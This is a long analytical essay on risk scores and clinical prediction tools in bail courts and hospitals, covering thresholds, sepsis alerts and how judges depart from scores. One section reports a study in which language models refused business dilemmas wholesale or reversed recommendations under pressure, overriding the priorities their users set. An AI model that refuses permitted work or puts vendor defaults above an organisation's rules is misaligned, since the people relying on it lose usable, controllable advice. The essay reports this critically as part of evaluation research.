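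The same score corresponds to different risks in different places. Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* lists a 70% chance of staying arrest-free for people with an NCA score of 6, whereas the Calaveras grid lists 47%. A 30% risk of arrest therefore corresponds to the highest score in Boone County but falls between a 3 and a 4 in Calaveras. A county that adopts the PSA does not know its own rates until it has used the tool for some time, and until then APPR's templates contain figures from the places where researchers developed the tool.

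### Rearrest and the purposes of a sentence

The threshold formula assumes that the predicted event is what the institution wants to prevent. At a bail hearing this is only roughly true. The NCA scale counts any new arrest, including one by citation or summons, so a 30% risk may be mostly a risk of arrest for minor offences. A value of B suited to robbery would then be much too high. Arrests also depend on where police patrol. According to APPR's guide, the scores for people charged with domestic violence or impaired driving predict only a new offence in general or a violent one. A judge in such a case is likely to worry about a repeat of the same offence.

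The gap between prediction and purpose is much wider in sentencing. A US federal judge must consider whether a sentence reflects the seriousness of the crime, deters others, protects the public and gives the defendant any training or treatment they need. A score that predicts rearrest is directly relevant only to protecting the public. It doesn't predict whether the sentence will deter others, and it cannot measure what the defendant deserves.

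Sometimes the purposes of sentencing conflict. Suppose a 19-year-old and a 50-year-old commit a burglary together. Youth usually raises a risk score, because younger people are more likely to be arrested again. Yet many judges treat youth as a reason for leniency, since a 19-year-old is less mature and arguably less to blame.

People who believe in desert often treat it as a limit, so that no gain in public safety would justify a sentence longer than the crime deserves. A court has to apply such a limit as a separate rule, because a large enough gain in safety could outweigh desert if it were just another weight in the formula. Predicting violent crime instead of any arrest would improve the estimate of danger, but the court would still need the separate rule.

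### Facts the score leaves out

A score gives the average risk for people with similar records, but a judge may know more about the individual. Suppose the defendant with a 30% risk has just started a job and moved in with a sister, and such changes are half as common among people who go on to be arrested as among those who don't. The odds of arrest fall from 3:7 to 1.5:7, a risk of about 18%. In the court with a 20% threshold, this information changes the decision from detention to release.

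APPR's guide calls its release levels "presumptive", meaning they are a starting point when there is no further information. Judges may also consider the defendant's work, family and housing, and what they hear from the prosecutor, the defence and any victims. The guide cites a study in which judges usually stayed within the grid.

Additional information improves the decision only if the score doesn't already include it. A judge who adds supervision because the defendant missed a hearing last year may be counting that fact twice, because it already added two points to the failure-to-appear (FTA) total. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment made a similar error when they treated the AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own.

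APPR advises courts to limit the types of situation in which they depart from the grid, because otherwise the exceptions may overwhelm it and make decisions inconsistent. A court that allows exceptions freely may lose most of the benefit of the score, but it needs some exceptions to make use of what the judge knows.

### Risk and what would reduce it

A pretrial risk score predicts what will happen, but the court needs to know how much a condition of release would change that outcome. A high score is often read as a sign that someone needs more supervision, although it doesn't show whether supervision would help. According to *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices*, pretrial tools are mostly designed for decisions based on risk, with less attention to people's needs.

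The threshold formula works for detention because jail prevents nearly all new offences in the community, but monitoring prevents only some of them. If monitoring prevents a share e, the court should impose it when p is above H / (e × V), where H is now the burden of monitoring. If it prevents none, no level of risk justifies it. Suppose monitoring is a hundredth as bad as the crime. If it prevents one crime in ten, the threshold is 10%, and the defendant with a 30% risk should be monitored. If it prevents one in fifty, the threshold is 50%, and the same defendant should not be.

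The real value of e may be close to zero for arrests. APPR's guide reports that studies have not found that monitoring reduces arrests, except for one that found a benefit only after 180 days or more. Monitoring does appear to improve court attendance among people at moderate or high risk of missing hearings, but two studies found that it made no difference or did harm among people at low risk. Court date reminders are cheap, hardly restrict anyone, and improve attendance by roughly 30 to 50%.

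New Jersey sends automated reminders to everyone it releases, which fits this evidence well. Its grid also requires more phone calls and meetings as the NCA score rises, but the evidence for these is much weaker. A high FTA score is a reasonable, if rough, guide to who would benefit from monitoring. People with a high NCA score are more likely to be arrested, but there is little reason to think that monthly meetings would prevent those arrests.

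### Written rules and rules in practice

Once an institution has chosen its weights and conditions, loading its written rules into the software may not be enough. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who worked at Xerox, made the influential argument in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that plans are resources people use while they act, and do not determine each action. Someone about to canoe down rapids may plan a route from the bank, but in the water they have to respond to the current. The plan is still useful because it puts them in a good position to do so.

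*Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (Li and Zhao, 2026) applies this idea to organisations that give AI systems their policies and procedures. It also draws on Julian Orr's study of photocopier technicians, who diagnosed faults by telling each other stories about past repairs, with details that the manuals left out. An AI system given only the manual lacks the exceptions and repairs that make the manual work.

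Li and Zhao identify four things that written rules tend to omit: where the rule fails, the facts needed to apply it to the present case, who must find those facts, and how a failure should change the rule. They propose recording each rule with a condition under which it holds, a real case in which it failed, and the question that distinguishes the two situations. Their example is a customer service rule that staff should express sympathy before discussing solutions. It fails when a customer who only wants to know the size of a refund becomes angrier with each expression of sympathy. The question for the next case is whether the customer wants to be heard or wants a remedy. If the system cannot determine this, it passes the case to a person, who knows exactly what to find out, which an instruction to "escalate complex cases" would not make clear.

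The proposal would probably improve some bail rules. A defendant with no record and low scores might go home and attack the partner he was already accused of assaulting. New Jersey raises the recommendation for everyone on certain charges. Li and Zhao's method would look for the fact that made the difference, which may be that the defendant was a threat to a particular person. Staff could then check for such a threat in later cases, without increasing supervision for people who pose no such threat.

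However, the method depends on recorded failures, and courts find out if a released defendant commits a crime but not if a detention was needless. A rulebook built from recorded failures would therefore tend to become stricter, even if needless detention were the more common mistake.

Li and Zhao discuss another weakness, which is that staff may hide failures if the record could be used against them. They also give a formula that puts an upper limit on the chance that the next case will reveal a deciding fact the rule lacks, though they stress that it cannot show a rule to be complete. If 100 independent cases in a row reveal no such fact, we can be 95% confident that the chance is at most about 3%. But the calculation is useless if people have stopped reporting problems, and doctors who fear a lawsuit and officers who fear discipline have reason to stop.

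Some mismatches have causes other than missing knowledge. The junior doctor who leaves a consultant's antibiotic prescription alone may know the right action but lack the standing to take it. New Jersey's prosecutors and the PSA's sponsors disagree about how much weight to give the charge, and past cases alone will not settle that disagreement.

The paper also contains no test with real staff or systems. Its formal argument is only that a system that records just whether a rule applies cannot distinguish cases that require a different action from cases that require asking a question. That is true, but it does not show that the method improves decisions. Li and Zhao acknowledge this and propose experiments comparing ordinary rules with their expanded ones.

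*Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the rules' authority instead of their failures. It separates hard constraints, which a system must satisfy, from soft ones, which guide it but allow exceptions. New Jersey's statute on machine guns is a hard constraint on the recommendation, whereas the grid is a soft one on the judge. Treating the grid as binding would remove the judge's discretion, and treating the statute as guidance could produce an unlawful recommendation. The researchers tried their approach in education, health care and financial auditing. Auditors who worked with the model discovered inconsistencies in their own criteria and refined them.

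Xu and colleagues also want systems to include unwritten professional norms, which designers must first learn from the people who follow them. This will often be useful, but a system that followed prescribing etiquette might withhold a correct alert from a junior doctor. An institution therefore has to decide which of its norms should be built in.

### Values built into a vendor's model

Language models raise a further problem because their training already gives some considerations more weight than others. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that vendors' training limits which recommendations a model will make, and that organisations can't remove those limits with better instructions. A published grid at least shows everyone which weights officials chose, whereas few people at a hospital or court would know what weights a language model applies when it drafts a recommendation.

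Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with one option that matched vendors' stated values and another that served a legitimate business aim. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can halt production or continue and monitor. Park ran each dilemma 50 times without pressure, then 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition. Park counted a reversal when a model that had favoured the vendor-aligned option without pressure chose the other one most of the time under pressure.

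| Model | Dilemmas in which it first favoured the vendor-aligned option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 8.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 25.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1.7% |

Training also changed which of five groups Llama ranked first in business decisions. Shareholders came first 69% of the time before training and 28% after, while customers went from 8% to 42%. The rankings remained about as unequal, so training had replaced one set of priorities with another.

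The experiment shows that vendors' training creates strong defaults, but Park's stronger claim, that organisations cannot change them, goes beyond the evidence. Even in the dilemmas where the untrained model leaned towards the vendor-aligned option, it chose that option only 58% of the time on average, so a small push could reverse its preference. More importantly, the prompts applied pressure without stating a rule. A model that refuses to keep a contaminated plant running because the company is short of money may be giving good advice. Park did not test whether it would still follow a hospital's written triage protocol or a court's detention standard. The example of a model that rejects a legally required way of rationing medical care is hypothetical. The models were also small, and larger systems have since overtaken them.

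Two findings are harder to dismiss. Google's Gemini refused to answer so many of the dilemmas that Park left it out of the main analysis, and a refusal removes all the options. In dilemmas about harm to third parties, GPT-5 mini reversed its recommendation in 78% of the tests under pressure and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11%, so an organisation that changes supplier may change how its system weighs competing considerations without noticing.

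Park recommends testing models on such dilemmas before relying on them, and again after each update. A court or hospital could improve on the experiment by putting its written rule in the prompt and using past cases that the rule clearly decides. If the model still recommends a different decision, the institution will know that the vendor's priorities have overridden its own.

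## How clinical teams receive and act on machine advice

A recommendation can comply with every written rule and still reach someone who lacks the time or authority to act on it. Sepsis is a good illness for studying this problem because several hospitals have used the same kind of model but sent its output to different people. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages organs and often kills. Early antibiotics and fluids can stop it, but its first signs look like those of many other illnesses, and no single test confirms it.

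American hospitals also treat sepsis under a formal rule. Since 2015 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the largest public insurance programmes, has required them to report how often they complete a set of steps called SEP-1. Staff must, for example, take blood cultures, measure lactate (a sign that tissues lack oxygen) and give broad-spectrum antibiotics within three hours of recognising possible sepsis. A sepsis model that improves a hospital's SEP-1 figures therefore does not necessarily save lives, or vice versa.

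### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced a tool called Sepsis Watch into its emergency department in November 2018. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe in *The Human Body is a Black Box* how they built it and why they gave it to nurses.

An earlier warning system at the hospital put automatic pop-up alerts into the electronic health record, more than 100 a day for some high-risk patients. Staff cancelled 86% of the alerts, or 63.4% according to *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish 2018), a pattern clinicians call alarm fatigue.

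Front-line physicians proposed the new project in 2016. Clinicians told the developers that most treatment failures happened because nobody followed up, rather than because nobody had noticed the sepsis. SEP-1 requires dozens of steps within six hours, so the developers designed most of the software to track whether staff had completed them. They started in the emergency department because more than 40% of the hospital's sepsis cases arose there.

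The prediction comes from a neural network trained on 32 million data points from the hospital's records. It combines fixed facts, such as earlier illnesses, with vital signs, laboratory results and drugs as these enter the record. Every hour it estimates the probability that a patient will meet the hospital's definition of sepsis within four hours. The scores come without explanations, which Sendak and colleagues accepted partly because the recommended treatment is the same whatever caused the sepsis.

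Before launch, the developers did local validation, testing the model on data and cases from the site that would use it. On emergency visits from March to August 2018, the model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.94, meaning that it scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who did not 94% of the time.

An iPad application shows each patient as a coloured card. A score above 60% turns the card red, and a patient who already meets the criteria for sepsis gets a black one. Clinicians chose the 60% threshold after several rounds of reviewing charts. At that threshold, about one red card in five was correct. A nurse watches the cards and, for each red or black one, phones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. If the physician rules out sepsis, the nurse moves the patient to a screened list. If the physician agrees that the patient needs treatment,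 the nurse tracks the SEP-1 steps until staff have finished them, and calls again if any are overdue.

The nurses belonged to the hospital's rapid response team, which helps wards with patients who are getting worse. Emergency physicians had no time to watch another screen, while monitoring patients was already the nurses' main job. The developers also hoped that physicians would pay more attention to a colleague's call than to a pop-up. The protocol did not allow nurses to diagnose or treat sepsis on their own, so physicians still made those decisions.

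### Nurses who telephone physicians

The protocol reversed the usual chain of command, since nurses do not normally call senior doctors to ask whether they have considered a diagnosis. Most of the nurses also had no working relationship with the emergency physicians, because the two groups worked in different parts of the hospital. One nurse remembers thinking "Are you kidding me?" on hearing the plan (Hao 2023, *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*).

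The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish and the sociologist Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied how staff made the arrangement work. *Repairing Innovation*, their 2020 report from the research institute Data & Society, argues that a new system breaks existing social arrangements and that people must mend them before the system can work. Nurses did most of this "repair work", as Elish and Watkins call it, at Duke.

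Sandhu (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, describes that work in detail, drawing on interviews with eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians. Four months after the launch, the nurses had developed their own methods. They grouped patients from the same area of the department into one call and avoided calling just before a shift change. Some began by asking whether it was a good time. They also read the patient's chart before each call, a step the developers had not planned, and mentioned something from it to show the physician they had looked.

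Several nurses enjoyed the role, which gave them more diagnostic work than usual, but the repair work was tiring. According to HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through*, a trade-press summary of the research, managing physicians' reactions took a toll on the nurses' well-being. Measures of the model's accuracy don't capture this effort, and a hospital that budgets only for software will underestimate what the tool costs to run.

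The physicians were less enthusiastic than the nurses. They disliked being interrupted, especially when they learned nothing new from the call. One had noticed that ordering blood cultures usually led to a call an hour later. If so, the model was partly responding to the physician's own suspicion of infection, and its warning was weaker evidence than it appeared, like the AI readings in Agarwal and colleagues' X-ray experiment. Another reported that at least two patients had gone to intensive care without a call from Sepsis Watch.

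Physicians also thought that they were the wrong audience. They argued that attending physicians at a large teaching hospital look for sepsis all the time, and that the tool would do more for trainees or for small hospitals with a poor record on sepsis. This is plausible, since advice adds little when the person rarely misses a case. When only the attending physician was called, that physician had to find the trainee and the bedside nurse and pass the message on.

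Nurses found it hard to time their calls to physicians. The model performed well in the first hour after a patient arrived, when the chart was nearly empty. Nurses were uncomfortable calling with so little information and often waited for more, which used up some of the warning time. If they waited too long, the physician had already started treatment and the call was a nuisance. After the interviews, the hospital stopped requiring calls about patients for whom the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or begun treatment.

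The nurses also limited how far they would press a case. One told Sandhu that she did not argue with a physician who was not worried about sepsis, because the physician had seen the patient and she was looking at a screen. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means that a correct warning goes no further once the physician rejects it. The junior doctors who left consultants' antibiotic prescriptions alone were in a similar position, although the Duke nurses had an official reason to raise the question. Early on, some physicians asked the nurses whether they could face a malpractice claim if they declined to treat.

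It is unclear how much the model itself contributed. Hao reports that managers and clinicians believed deaths from sepsis had fallen dramatically, but describes the evidence as anecdotal. Royer (2020), summarizing *Repairing Innovation*, notes that Elish and Watkins wondered whether the calls helped mainly by keeping sepsis in physicians' minds. One physician told Sandhu that he had become more vigilant and imagined the Sepsis Watch staff watching from upstairs. If vigilance was the main cause of any improvement, regular calls from nurses without a model might have done nearly as well. A trial comparing the two would answer the question.

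Most of these accounts come from people close to the project. Sendak and colleagues developed the tool, four of Sandhu's fifteen interviewees had helped design it, and several of Sandhu's co-authors are named as inventors of the tool. Elish and Watkins had independent funding and still regarded the introduction as a success.

### Professional discretion and the other Duke principles

Sendak and colleagues advise developers to define the problem in its local context, build relationships with the people affected, respect professional discretion and maintain regular feedback between designers and users. At Duke, defining the problem locally shifted the project's main focus from detection to follow-up. To build relationships, the developers involved nurses and emergency physicians in design, and the hospital created a full-time post for someone to work with front-line staff. A committee of clinical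 and technical leaders met monthly to review individual cases, and a second version of the interface appeared two months into the pilot. The team also openly discussed whether to switch the system off if it missed its targets.

Respecting discretion meant that the model would identify patients for a closer look and the physician would decide. Sendak and colleagues argue that this made the tool more useful, because nurses developed a new skill in assessing patients remotely and physicians did not have to defend their role. In the earlier formula, discretion protects *b*, the share of cases in which a person rightly resists wrong advice. Four in five red cards were false alarms, so requiring physicians to treat every one would have given many patients unnecessary antibiotics. But discretion also lowers *a*, because physicians can reject correct warnings.

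According to Royer, emergency physicians objected that Sepsis Watch hindered their professional discretion, even though they made every treatment decision. A physician who must explain a choice to a nurse by telephone, and expects another call if the steps are incomplete, has less freedom in practice than the protocol suggests. Some of this pressure was intended. The clinicians who proposed the project thought poor follow-up was the problem, and a hospital cannot improve how reliably physicians complete a protocol without disturbing them to some extent.

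Good working relationships cannot replace information about the model. One physician told Elish that "machine learning" had negative connotations for doctors and that "predictive analytics" was the preferred term. A softer name may reduce resistance, but it does not help physicians judge a score. Months later, nurses and physicians in Sandhu's interviews said that they did not understand the model well enough to assess it, and physicians sometimes asked nurses to explain scores that the nurses did not understand either. Physicians asked for a list of cases that they had missed and the model had caught, which the hospital could provide. The list would show them when to accept a warning if it also included the model's mistakes.

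Elish argues that Sepsis Watch succeeded largely because the hospital's own clinicians built it for one department, although researchers have since validated it at another hospital group. Most hospitals cannot take two and a half years to develop a model, so they buy one.

### The alert burden of Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the electronic health record that many American hospitals use, and offers a sepsis model with it. The first version was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient and converts the total into a probability. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an influential outside evaluation of the model. According to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, they found that at standard settings the model flagged 33% of admitted patients with sepsis (its sensitivity), and that 12% of the patients it flagged had or developed sepsis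 (its positive predictive value, or PPV).

We can estimate the burden on staff from these two figures if we assume that 7% of admitted patients develop sepsis. Of every 1,000 patients, 70 would then have sepsis, and the model would flag 23 of them and miss 47. Those 23 are 12% of all flagged patients, so the model would flag about 190 in total, including nearly 170 without sepsis. That is 18% of the 930 patients without sepsis, so the model's specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom it correctly leaves unflagged, is about 82%.

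In general,

PPV = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

As the formula shows, a model whose specificity sounds respectable can still overwhelm a ward with false alerts, because patients without sepsis greatly outnumber those with it. In the example, if a nurse spends ten minutes checking each flagged chart, it takes about 32 hours to find 23 patients, some of whom the physicians would have recognised anyway. Specificity would have to rise to about 97.5% for half of the alerts to be correct.

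The table applies the same model, with a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 82%, to hospitals where sepsis is more or less common.

| Patients with sepsis, per 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 13 | 176 | 4% |
| 70 | 23 | 47 | 167 | 12% |
| 200 | 66 | 134 | 144 | 31% |

A model can therefore look much better in one hospital than in another without being any better at distinguishing patients who have the condition from those who don't. Duke's PPV of 20% does not prove that its model was better than Epic's, because more than 20% of the adults admitted through Duke's emergency department develop sepsis by Duke's definition, and the two evaluations counted alerts differently.

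Epic has since released a second version, which performs better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Performance varied considerably between institutions, and the alert burden was high. Positive predictive value was low, meaning many alerts were false alarms. The researchers recommend that each hospital validate the model locally, plan how staff will handle false positives and silence some alerts.

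The number of false alarms also depends on whether researchers count patients or alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the second version had an AUC of 0.86 when judged once per hospital stay, and 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis. When each prediction was judged separately, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. The model scores a patient repeatedly during a stay, and only a few of those scores come shortly before sepsis begins, so the prevalence in the formula is much lower. A hospital manager who reads the per-stay figures may approve a system that nurses soon learn to ignore because most of its alerts are false.

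A hospital can reduce the burden on physicians by having other staff check alerts first. At WellSpan Health, remote nurses assess each alert before they contact the clinical team, and the hospital group has also adjusted the alert settings, according to *Remote Response Team and Customized Alert Settings Help Improve Management of Sepsis* (2023) from AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality. As at Duke, this moves the work of dealing with false alarms from physicians to people whose job includes time for it, but doesn't make the model more accurate.

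### COMPOSER and alerts addressed to nurses

Researchers at the University of California San Diego (UCSD) studied COMPOSER, a deep learning model that also warned nurses, but through an alert in the health record. They followed 6,217 adults with sepsis at two emergency departments between January 2021 and April 2023 and compared the 705 days before the hospital switched on the alert with the 145 days after. The share of patients who died in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative drop of 17%. Compliance with the sepsis steps rose by 5.0 points, and patients' organ function over the 72 hours after sepsis began also improved slightly.

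This is stronger evidence than most sepsis tools have, but the design is weak. The researchers used a statistical model of the earlier period to predict how many patients would have died without the alert, adjusting for differences they had measured. Because they did not assign patients or physicians to the alert at random, anything else that changed at about the same time could have affected the result. The earlier period included much of the Covid-19 pandemic, while the later one covered a single winter and spring. An alert can also lead staff to test more patients and discover milder cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded sepsis patients even if the same number of people die.

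The later period was also short. If patients arrived at a steady rate, it included about 1,060 of them, so a fall of 1.9 percentage points means about 20 fewer deaths than the researchers' model predicted. That would be an important benefit if real, but a few unusual weeks could account for a good part of it. A randomised trial, or a staggered introduction across many hospitals, would give a much firmer answer.

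When an alert goes to a nurse, both the nurse and a physician have to act on it before treatment changes. If nurses act on 80% of correct alerts and physicians respond to 60% of the cases that nurses raise, only 48% of the correct alerts have any effect. Training physicians to accept more advice will achieve little if nurses do not pass it on. In *It Takes Two to Make It Right*, Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer (2025) worked with University Hospitals in Cleveland, Ohio, to study how nurses' responses to sepsis alerts affect physicians' compliance with the required process. Evaluators who record only the physician's orders may blame the physician for a delay that began earlier.

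Nurses can also improve the chain by stopping false alarms. Suppose the nurses in the example dismiss 70% of the false alerts and pass on 80% of the correct ones. The share of alerts that are correct then rises from 12% among those the nurses receive to 27% among those that reach the physician, who has more reason to take each one seriously. Whether nurses filter alerts this well depends on what they can see, how much time they have and whether anyone will criticise them for dismissing an alert for a patient who later dies.

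### Better compliance with a disputed rule

UCSD has also tested AI feedback on SEP-1 compliance in a trial. Hospitals normally measure compliance by having staff read through a sample of charts, which is slow and expensive. In the trial reported in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026), a language model judged compliance when each patient was discharged. The trial randomly assigned 66 emergency physicians to receive targeted feedback based on those judgements or to continue as usual.

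Physicians who received feedback complied in 82.9% of cases, compared with 70.1% for those who did not. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 13.0 percentage points, with a wide confidence interval from 2.5 to 23.4. Expert reviewers agreed with the language model's judgement 92% of the time. Deaths within 30 days and admissions to intensive care did not differ significantly between the two groups.

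This feedback reached the person with authority to change the treatment and did not interrupt anyone during an emergency. It came too late to help the patient it concerned, so any benefit had to come from how physicians treated or documented later patients. The groups differed most on the requirement to give a set volume of fluid, which physicians missed in 13.2% of cases without feedback and 1.7% with it. Boussina and colleagues describe this component as sensitive to documentation. Some physicians may have given more fluid, while others may only have recorded more carefully what they gave or why they did not.

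Another weakness, according to physicians who rated the study for a McMaster University service, is that the physicians in the trial knew which group they were in. This could have influenced which patients they treated, and the groups ended up with 180 and 121 patients. One reviewer also thought the trial was too small to detect an effect on outcomes that matter to patients.

Even a much larger trial might have found no effect on deaths, because complying with SEP-1 may not save lives. CMS adopted the measure based on evidence that patients who received all the steps were less likely to die. *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle*, from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre CIDRAP, reports a study of 590 patients at four teaching hospitals. Of the patients whose care complied, 11.9% died, compared with 16.1% of the rest. But the rest were older and sicker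 when they arrived, and more of them had another serious illness or needed an urgent procedure. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, the odds of death were about the same in both groups (odds ratio 1.08, 95% CI 0.61 to 1.91).

That interval is wide enough to include a substantial benefit or harm, so the study cannot show that SEP-1 makes no difference. A systematic review published a month earlier also found no evidence that compliance improves survival. The Infectious Diseases Society of America has asked CMS to replace the measure with one based on patients' outcomes, adjusted for how ill they were. Meanwhile, CMS has decided to tie hospital payments to compliance. Defenders of SEP-1 could say that a standard checklist protects patients a busy department would otherwise forget, and this benefit might occur mostly in hospitals with worse care than these four.

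The doubt about SEP-1 also affects how we should read the COMPOSER result. Even if compliance explained the entire unadjusted mortality gap of 4.2 points, a 5-point rise in compliance would lower mortality by only about 0.2 points. The reported fall was nine times as large. Either the alert helped in ways the compliance measure does not capture, such as bringing treatment forward within the permitted hours, or something else caused much of the fall.

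A tool that improves SEP-1 compliance may still be worth buying for a hospital because CMS pays for compliance. The tool then fits the rule very well, and whether it helps patients depends on the rule itself. Because the payment system rewards compliance, staff may spend time on documentation and give antibiotics and fluids to some patients who do not need them. Hospitals that evaluate these tools should therefore report deaths, organ failure and unnecessary treatment alongside compliance.

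### Decisions that a team makes over time

Sepsis tools support a decision with an obvious moment, when someone orders antibiotics or decides not to, but many hospital decisions have no such moment. For *The anatomy of clinical decision-making* (2024), Becker and Hoyer spent 27 months observing the introduction of a system that supported decisions to discharge patients from the intensive care unit of a large academic hospital. Its designers had assumed that an individual intensivist, a doctor who specialises in intensive care, makes that decision at one particular moment.

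Becker and Hoyer found that discharge was a drawn-out process involving several people in different places and at different times. For example, a nurse might notice in the evening that a patient is breathing more easily, a physiotherapist might test the patient's strength the next morning, and staff on the receiving ward might say at noon that they have no bed until four. A score that appears on the intensivist's screen at the morning round would come partway through this process. Even an accurate score may change nothing, because the intensivist is not deciding alone and the shortage of beds determines when the patient can move.

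Making the score more accurate or explaining it better would not solve this problem. The hospital could show the score to everyone involved, update it when the team learns something new, or redirect the tool to a narrower question that one person does answer, such as whether the patient can manage without a ventilator. Becker and Hoyer recommend that designers study how staff reach a decision before building the tool. This takes time, but much less than finding out after installation that no single person makes the decision the tool was built to support.

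When teams share decisions, it is also harder to notice what a tool displaces. In an ethnography of two English hospitals introducing an algorithm that detects acute kidney injury, Bailey and colleagues (2020) found that coordinating around the algorithm could obscure the work of caring for patients. In *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), 25 US ambulance clinicians raised a related worry, that AI would disturb the shared situational awareness their teams rely on. They were mostly describing what they expected from future tools, so their concerns are weaker evidence than the hospital observations.

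Some tools reach the right person at the right time but fit badly with the steps that follow. Beede and colleagues' 2020 study of eye screening in Thailand describes a well-known case. Nurses photographed the eyes of people with diabetes, and a Google deep learning system checked the images for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Previously the nurses sent the photographs to specialists and waited weeks for a reading, so immediate results were potentially a large improvement.

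However, the system accepted only good photographs, and many clinics had no room dark enough to take them. It rejected about a fifth of the images. The study protocol then required the nurse to refer the patient to a specialist, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong in the photograph. For some patients this meant a long journey and a lost day's work, and nurses knew who would struggle to go. Rejecting poor images is a sensible precaution, because a wrong all-clear could lead to someone losing their sight, but combined with the referral rule it sent healthy people to hospital. The clinics could have dealt with this by darkening the rooms, or by having a specialist review the rejected photographs remotely before asking anyone to travel.

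## How judges follow and depart from risk scores

The best-known argument for giving judges risk scores comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained a model on arrests in New York City and simulated what would happen if courts detained the people it rated as the highest risk. In the simulation, courts could cut crime by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or detain up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" in these figures mostly means failing to appear in court, the only risk that New York law asked judges to consider. But the researchers also found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and found that courts could make these gains while reducing racial disparities.

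The model's ranking suggested that judges were making large mistakes. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear in court and 62.7% were rearrested.

These gains depend on courts following the ranking. In practice, judges see a score but can ignore it, and studies of real courts have found much smaller benefits.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

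Courts never learn what detained defendants would have done if released, so the data contains outcomes, or "labels", only for the people judges released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose a model rates a man as low risk, but the judge hears him threaten a witness and detains him. The detention looks needless in the data, though the judge may have been right. Released defendants with similar records are a poor guide to what he would have done, since perhaps none of them threatened anyone.

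Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by using differences between judges. New York courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, so a lenient judge and a strict judge see similar defendants. The method is easiest to follow with invented numbers for 100 defendants per judge.

| Who decides | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 15 |
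| Lenient judge, after which the model detains the ten riskiest people released | 80 | 12 |

The strict judge detained ten more people than the lenient judge and prevented three missed hearings. The model would have prevented six by detaining the same number. The court knows these outcomes because the lenient judge released all 90 people. In the real data, stricter judges drew their extra detainees from the whole range of predicted risk instead of starting with the riskiest. By following the model, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing only 48.2% as many people.

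The comparison can test the effect of detaining more of the people a lenient judge released, but not of releasing people whom even that judge detained. For their larger simulations, the researchers had to estimate how detained people would have behaved from the behaviour of similar defendants whom judges had released.

Judges may also want something other than what the model predicts. Kleinberg and colleagues checked some such aims, including preventing violence and avoiding racial inequity. But a decision made for an aim that doesn't show up in figures on crime or race, such as keeping a young person out of jail, would still look like a mistake.

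### Kentucky's mandatory scores

In 2011 Kentucky's legislature required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Release without money bail became the default for defendants at low or moderate risk, but judges could depart from it by giving a brief reason. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018).

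In the months after the law took effect, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, and it rose more among those the tool rated as low or moderate risk (The Intercept, 2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of the gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. Habit may not be the whole explanation, since Criminal Legal News reports that changes in the law gave judges more leeway to ignore the recommendations and that nobody oversaw how judges used them.

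The effect on detention was small even at first. A judge who replaces a modest money bail with a promise to return changes little for a defendant who could have paid. Missed hearings and pretrial crime rose along with releases. In Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation, courts release low-risk detainees and detain high-risk defendants instead, whereas Kentucky's default only encouraged judges to release more people.

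Judges also departed from the default unequally. Alex Albright, an economist, found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that Kentucky's policy widened the racial gap in bail decisions. Judges in counties with more white defendants changed their practice more than other judges did. Among similar defendants rated as moderate risk, the same judge was also more likely to override the lenient default if the defendant was Black. Stevenson, quoted in Criminal Legal News, described judges as taking "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants.

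Risk scores may change how judges treat poverty. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges sentenced fictional defendants, some with a risk estimate and some without. The estimate lowered the probability of incarceration for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4% and raised it for relatively poor ones from 45.8% to 61.2%. Perhaps the estimate shifts judges' attention from blame, where poverty can be a reason for leniency, to risk, where it can count against the defendant. The judges were not deciding real cases, so the size of the effect in court could be quite different.

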